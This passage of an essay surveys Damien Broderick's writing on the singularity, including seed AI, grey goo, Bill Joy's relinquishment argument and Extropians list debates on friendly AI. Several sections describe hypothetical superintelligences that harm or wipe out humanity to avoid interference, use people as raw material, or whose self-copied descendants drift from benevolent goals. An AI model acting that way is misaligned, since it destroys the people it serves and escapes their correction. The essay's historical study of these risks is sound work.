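Biologists could reach the same scale by another path, since cells and viruses already work with molecules. Broderick expected genetics to extend life first and improve minds later. This route also depended on computing, because researchers would need powerful computers to work out how proteins fold. About half a century had passed between the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and the reading of the human genome. If people took as long again to understand and improve their genes, they would do so by about 2050, though he thought 2025 or 2030 more likely if computers kept improving.

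*The Last Mortal Generation* (1999) is about the first part of this route. A *New Scientist* notice that Broderick discussed on the Extropians list called it a "robust, determinedly cheerful survey of death". Alan Kerr, an emeritus professor of plant pathology at the University of Adelaide, said the book "scared me witless" in a radio talk that Broderick also passed on. Kerr asked what conquering death within a generation or two would do to society and the environment, and why green campaigners attacked genetically modified crops instead.

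Koval raised Broderick's suggestion that immortality might require voluntary or compulsory sterilisation, since people who don't die leave less room for children. When asked what undying people would be like, Broderick said the worst answer was that they would be the same as now, playing bingo for a thousand years. He hoped that people who kept the vigour of youth would use the time to become wise.

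He developed this in *Trans and Post* (2013), adapted from his book *Ferocious Minds* (2005). He expected people to start by repairing their bodies and later, perhaps, to become posthuman, when augmented people might meet AI minds or blend with them. In one passage, a teacher in 2050 explains reproduction to a class. A specialist called an "Optimist" chooses the parents' cells with the fewest harmful mutations, then adds artificial chromosomes that correct the remaining errors and carry genes for quick thinking and long life. Broderick took the idea from the biophysicist Gregory Stock, who had also suggested ways to undo a mistake. For instance, doctors could put marker sequences on both sides of an added gene, and a pill could later activate an enzyme that cuts out everything between them.

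The essay is partly a reply to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to ban radical changes to the human genome because he thought human dignity rested on a shared human nature. Broderick saw no reason why enhanced people should be less than human, or less emotional and kind. He also disagreed with the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who was certain that endless life would lose its meaning. Broderick argued that nobody, including himself, could know this about people a thousand years old, and he thought anyone who tired of living should be free to stop.

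His answer on inequality is weaker. Fukuyama feared a lasting division between people with improved genes and people without them. Broderick replied that the benefits of knowledge tend to spread, and contrasted his own modest comforts with the poverty in which his parents had raised six children. Yet he also called a world where only the rich and powerful live longer "the most frightening apartheid one could imagine". Sandberg offered a more useful test, arguing that genetic improvements would create a hereditary upper class only if they spread through society much more slowly than one generation replaces another. He thought such a slow spread highly unlikely.

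### Writing a seed AI

Broderick's last route is a plan he took from Yudkowsky. Its supporters would set out to write a seed AI rather than wait for faster computers to produce AI, so the date would depend mainly on how much effort they put into the software.

The plan relies on programs being easier to inspect and change than brains. A programmer can read a program line by line, change a line and run the result. Nobody can do this with a brain, because genes and chemical signals grew it without leaving a readable design. A machine of ordinary human ability might therefore be able to rebuild its own mind, which a person of the same ability cannot do. It could also test changes on a copy of itself and keep only those that worked.

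Broderick thought that a human-level machine would take the next step in less time than the decades thousands of people had spent building it, because it would combine human understanding with a computer's speed and memory. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. The combined player could wonder about a move and examine a million positions within a fraction of a second. A human-level machine could examine its own code in the same way. Even a seed AI on a slow computer might eventually learn to design better hardware.

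This makes a long wait less likely but doesn't rule it out. Hanson's point that people make the easiest improvements first applies to programs too. Readable code has turned out to be less common than Broderick expected. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose abilities come from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can print the numbers but can explain only some of what the numbers do.

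AI now helps with its own development, but as an assistant to human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had roughly doubled in pace, based partly on evidence Anthropic would not let METR publish. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

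### Why there might be no Spike

Broderick also listed ways none of this would happen. War or an asteroid might destroy civilisation, or poorer countries might ruin the environment by industrialising with dirty coal. AI and nanotechnology might prove too difficult, or governments might suppress them. Change might also slow down as the whole world became comfortable, an outcome he thought many people assumed without examining it.

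The most interesting case is AI that reaches human level and then stalls. Evolution has not produced a superintelligent human in the last hundred thousand years, so minds may have a limit near Einstein's level. Researchers might copy human abilities and then be unable to surpass them, even with the machines' help. But the size of the birth canal and the food people could gather or hunt constrained the human brain. Engineers have neither problem, so the absence of superintelligent humans is weak evidence of where machines would stop. As Broderick noted, even machines no cleverer than people would change the world greatly.

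Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and critic, objected instead that a technology can be possible but still cost too much, or matter too little, to the society that would have to pay for it. Crewed flights to the Moon, for example, stopped in 1972 although engineers knew how to continue them. In an essay published alongside *Trans and Post*, Blackford welcomed transhumanism but accepted that predictions about how societies will take up new technologies are unreliable.

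Broderick thought the scenarios without a Spike were all unlikely unless a demagogue exploited people's fears to stop research. A better reason to expect a Spike is his point that firms pay for research into the next chip, so no government has to make superhuman minds its top priority. This argument works well for computers and AI, where each step can earn money. It is weaker for uploading, because scientists must scan and understand an entire brain before anyone has an upload to sell.

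## The dangers he saw, his later writing and his influence

Broderick looked forward to most of what *The Spike* describes, but he thought some of it could kill everyone. He feared self-copying machines that would consume the living world, assemblers in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and superintelligences with motives that nobody could guess.

### Grey goo, weapons and spare parts

A molecular assembler that could copy itself might escape and keep copying itself until it had turned everything within reach, including living things, into more assemblers. Writers on nanotechnology call this "grey goo". Drexler calculated in *Engines of Creation* that if each machine copies itself in a thousand seconds, one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw materials first.

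That condition matters because an assembler designed to run on purified chemicals would not work outside the factory. Sceptics compared an escaped assembler to a car that goes wild and learns to live off tree sap. In October 2000, Yudkowsky recalled this objection on the Extropians list and wrote that he would start worrying the day cars learned to reproduce. Machines that copy themselves might vary and adapt in ways that cars cannot, but engineers could make them depend on an ingredient not found in nature.

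Broderick also worried about assemblers that worked as intended. They could make almost anything, including weapons, so a state that had them before its rivals could arm itself very quickly. The novelist David Brin raised a similar worry in Hanson's 1998 collection. He thought that the means of mass destruction were already spreading to small groups and individuals, and that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save humanity. He therefore believed a singularity was likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for a singularity but not evidence that one will come.

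Broderick's third fear was that a superintelligence might reuse the atoms in human bodies for its own purposes, even if it hated no one. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians list asked what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating billions of people, given the time and energy it would take. Yudkowsky answered that it would need no motive. It might see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use them "for spare parts".

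### The reply to Bill Joy

The best-known warning of the period was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but a small group with enough knowledge might release something that copies itself. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, a policy he called relinquishment.

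Broderick replied that Joy was right to worry but that the risks were worth taking. In his 1998 comment for Hanson, he wrote that people spend a quarter of a century learning the basics of being human and lose at least as much again to failing health. He thought the Spike might end disease and ageing, and might make some old conflicts pointless, since nobody would need to steal what they could make at home.

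This judgement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation (not Broderick's) shows. Around 2000, about 52 million people died each year, or 0.85 per cent of a world population of about 6.1 billion. If a successful Spike would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if it cut the risk of killing everyone alive by more than 0.85 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

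Broderick thought moratoriums might delay the Spike but would not stop it. The incentives he described elsewhere support this view, since a firm or country that gave up research would fall behind those that continued. Sandberg's argument against a nanotechnology monopoly also applies, because whoever enforced a worldwide ban would have to find and stop every rival project.

Broderick wanted public debate and a "think-ahead" programme instead of a ban, so that people would consider the consequences before the machines arrived. But such a programme needs time, and a moratorium is one way to get it. His objection is therefore much stronger against Joy's hope of giving up a technology permanently than against a pause to prepare.

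### Whether he knew how to make a superintelligence safe

Bostrom approached the problem of motives differently in Hanson's 1998 collection. He expected a superintelligence to have whatever values its makers gave it, and to keep them. He argued that a machine need not rebel and choose a worthier goal, as many people assume any sufficiently intelligent being would, because that tendency was at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

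He also allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if its makers made "a serious mistake". He gave the possibility just a couple of sentences and did not discuss how to prevent it. Even so, engineers could work on the problem as he described it, because the machine's motives would depend on what its makers did.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how fast events move. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, argued in the same collection that even very fast minds of human quality would need help from slower people and would have to wait for the results of experiments. Those delays might give people time to notice and correct a mistake, but they would have almost none if change were as fast as on Broderick's nearly vertical graph.

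The Extropians argued about these questions in September 2000, in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" In one exchange, a member imagined being an AI and resenting requests for help with people's "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that a person would feel that way because people had evolved to, and that this was no guide to how an AI would feel.

Broderick's first contribution answered a question from Barbara Lamar, who became his wife, about how others felt about being among the last members of the human species. He said he could have called his latest book *The Last Human Generation*. He expected "current-model humans" to be extinct within a century, "not by death, but by enhanced transformation", and was amused that this made traditionally religious people uncomfortable. The message helps to explain his reply to Joy, who feared the end of the human species, because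 Broderick expected the species to end even if everything went well.

Later that month Broderick questioned Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would not split into many competing kinds unless it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense. He found this odd coming from someone who accepted evolution by mutation and selection, because it seemed to assume either that superintelligences would never choose to copy themselves or that they would copy themselves without error.

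If the machines copied themselves and the copies sometimes differed, the versions that copied themselves most would become the most common. A drive to reproduce could therefore spread even if no designer had put it there, and the descendants of a friendly machine might not be friendly.

Part of this objection has a good answer, because computers can check copies far more reliably than cells can. With a 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, a random error has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of going unnoticed. But a machine that improves itself has to change its own program deliberately. A checksum can show that the new version is different, but not whether it still has the same goals. Broderick did not take the argument that far. In his next message, he mostly joked about his choice of words and explained that he had been thinking of Wil McCarthy's novel *Bloom*.

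In October, members of the list discussed whether anyone was working on the problem. Brian Atkins wrote that some AI researchers were waking up to "the all important friendly AI issue". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to be reliably benevolent. Yudkowsky was less impressed. He reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference, but he thought Minsky had not got very far. He wrote that Goertzel expected a friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy.

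Broderick doubted that the idea would appeal to mainstream AI researchers. He wrote that they would see it as premature, like designing a horse and buggy with a windshield to withstand the sound barrier, but added that this was not his own view. Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving horse and buggy would be different.

In these exchanges Broderick took the danger seriously and found a gap in one of Yudkowsky's arguments, but he proposed no way to make a superintelligence safe.

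### *Transcension* and "Terrible Angels"

His novel *Transcension* (2002) imagines that the problem has somehow solved itself. A powerful, benevolent AI called the Aleph controls the Earth. According to Blackford's *Post-human Futures*, people like those of today survive only in fairly small enclaves that the Aleph has willingly set aside for them. These societies have given up advanced technology to varying degrees, and one regards machines as the work of the devil. The Aleph is growing impatient with its remaining limits and wants more power and freedom.

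The people in the enclaves therefore depend on the goodwill of something they can't control. That goodwill could come from the Aleph's partly human origin. A street gang kills Mohammed Kasim Abdel-Malek, a lawyer from roughly the present day, and his frozen brain becomes one of the sources for the Aleph's mind. Such an AI might share some human values, though plenty of people have been cruel once they had power.

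Because such a mind is difficult to portray, Broderick kept mostly to human narrators. The main one is Amanda, a bored young woman who rides on the outside of supersonic freight trains for fun and becomes involved with the community that rejects machines. According to SF Encyclopedia, it is useful for stories set after a singularity to include this kind of untypical character, with whom today's readers can sympathise. Amanda's clipped slang made her harder for some readers to sympathise with. Blackford found it off-putting at first but easy to get used to, while Howe (2005), in *'Transcension'*, thought it got in the reader's way.

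Howe also noticed that Broderick leaves the Aleph's technology largely unexplained, because minds much better than ours devised it. This fits the premise, but it means the novel can't explain how anyone might build a benevolent AI. Howe suspected Broderick wrote the book partly to answer people who doubted that AI was possible, since it includes real quotations on the subject.

As a critic, Broderick discussed the same difficulty in "Terrible Angels", an essay on science fiction and the singularity. According to the Author Wars entry on *Terrible Angels*, the first version appeared in the collection *Histories of the Future* (2000). He reworked it for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012 and surveyed how novels such as Charles Stross's *Accelerando* deal with the singularity.

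Science fiction writers often imagine where a trend leads, which lets them warn readers of coming disasters. Broderick asked what would happen to this method if one S-curve kept replacing another ever faster. He wrote that there would then be "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance". He must have written this line for the later version, because the Fukushima nuclear accident happened in 2011.

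The line is hard to reconcile with his reply to Joy. If nobody can identify a disaster in advance, people in a think-ahead programme have little to discuss. But Broderick posed the idea as a question, and he had already named several possible disasters. Grey goo and indifferent machines are specific enough for people to prepare for, even if the world after the Spike is not.

Forecasters who go further than others risk being too optimistic. The engineer and writer G. Harry Stine complained in 1961 and 1985 that science fiction was too conservative. When Broderick asked for his view in 1996, Stine replied that it was "STILL too conservative", and did not mention that his own projections had proved wildly optimistic.

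### *Intelligence Unbound*

*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) collected twenty-one chapters by other writers on intelligent machines and uploaded minds. In his introduction, "Machines of Loving Grace (Let's Hope)", Broderick expected machines to reach and pass the highest levels of human ability in the next 25 to 100 years, or between about 2039 and 2114. In the 2001 edition of *The Spike* he had given 2050 as the latest date for the Spike itself.

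He based part of this on a Japanese supercomputer that, as he reported it, had taken 40 minutes to simulate one per cent of one second of human brain activity. Simulating a whole brain at normal speed would need a machine about 240,000 times faster, which is about eighteen doublings, or 27 years if computers double in power every eighteen months. Broderick rounded this to "perhaps 30 more years", and added that researchers might find ways to do it sooner on smaller machines.

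Broderick also returned to safety in the introduction, asking whether designers could "defang hazardous AIs" and make them obedient, and whether that would be slavery. He wondered if people could at least encourage AIs smarter than themselves to be benevolent, and whether anyone could enforce friendship once people could no longer understand them. He left these questions to the contributors.

He did, however, develop the evolutionary argument he had used against Yudkowsky in 2000. He expected AIs, uploads, enhanced people and ordinary people to share the world as separate intelligent species, and he thought competition was fiercest between close relatives. He wrote that human ancestors wiped out the other hominins and that chimpanzees and bonobos survive only because people let them. AIs, uploads and humans would all face "the same Darwinian neighborhood pressures".

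Broderick's comparison gives the strongest reason to fear uploads, because they would want much of what people want. It suggests less conflict with an AI very unlike us, since people do not usually fight birds and bees for living space. But people often destroy the homes of birds and bees without regarding them as rivals, and Yudkowsky's remark about spare parts covers that case better.

Broderick had also become less concerned about whether an upload is the same person as the original. He wrote that the question was still unsettled but in one sense moot, because people who believed they would survive uploading would buy the service as soon as it existed. Their copies would probably have no regrets, since they would have the originals' memories and beliefs.

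The rest of the book contains much more on uploading than on safety. In a review of *Intelligence Unbound* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer counted four chapters on superintelligent AI, with the other seventeen mostly about uploading, and suggested that AI might be the older topic, with little of general interest left to say. In the chapter that deals most directly with safety, Goertzel and Joel Pitt propose developing AI as open-source software so that people can decide democratically which values it should have. Their proposal deals more with who should choose the values than with how to make sure that a machine keeps them.

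### Influence

Broderick said that he had gathered notions already in circulation, and the main ideas did come from Good, Vinge and Drexler. Later writers on AI risk worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal or treat people as raw material, but Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all raised versions of those worries by 2000. Broderick's main contributions were the name "the Spike" and a readable account of other people's arguments, including the young Yudkowsky's.

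Broderick made his best original point about safety, on copying and selection, in an email to the Extropians mailing list. A reader commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI, noted that the list's archive had blocked search engines, so none of its messages appeared on Google. The reader then posted a copy that search engines could index. Until then, few people outside the list were likely to come across what Broderick had written there.

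Other writers on the singularity knew the book, and Hanson included Broderick in his 1998 collection. In an essay written after 2005, Goertzel told readers new to the subject to start with Kurzweil's two books and *The Spike* before reading Yudkowsky. This is good evidence that people used the book as an introduction, though by then Kurzweil's books came first on the list.

Academic editors also included Broderick's work. "Terrible Angels", about science fiction, appeared in a 2012 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that responded to the philosopher David Chalmers's work on the singularity. Daniel Dennett, Susan Blackmore, Hanson and Goertzel also contributed to the issue. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprinted the discussion from Hanson's collection, including Broderick's comment. Neither publication shows that scholars treated *The Spike* as the source of a theory.

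The term "the Spike" had some success among literary critics. In *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike*, a review of a book on nanotechnology and culture, Raulerson (2011) introduces the coming upheaval as what Vinge calls the Singularity and Broderick calls the Spike. Raulerson plays on Broderick's word in the title but otherwise mostly uses Vinge's, as nearly everyone now does.

The obituaries of 2025 described Broderick mainly as a writer and critic of science fiction. Horton, in Black Gate, named *The Spike* as one of his three most notable science books but spent far more space on the fiction, which he thought somewhat underappreciated. SF Encyclopedia's entry, updated that April, calls *The Spike* "a notable study" of the singularity but suggests that *Reading by Starlight* may have been his most widely influential work. Suggest lists *The Spike* among his other non-fiction and quotes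 a tribute from Sandberg, who had argued with him about the singularity in the 1990s. Sandberg called him "an incisive thinker about fiction and the future".
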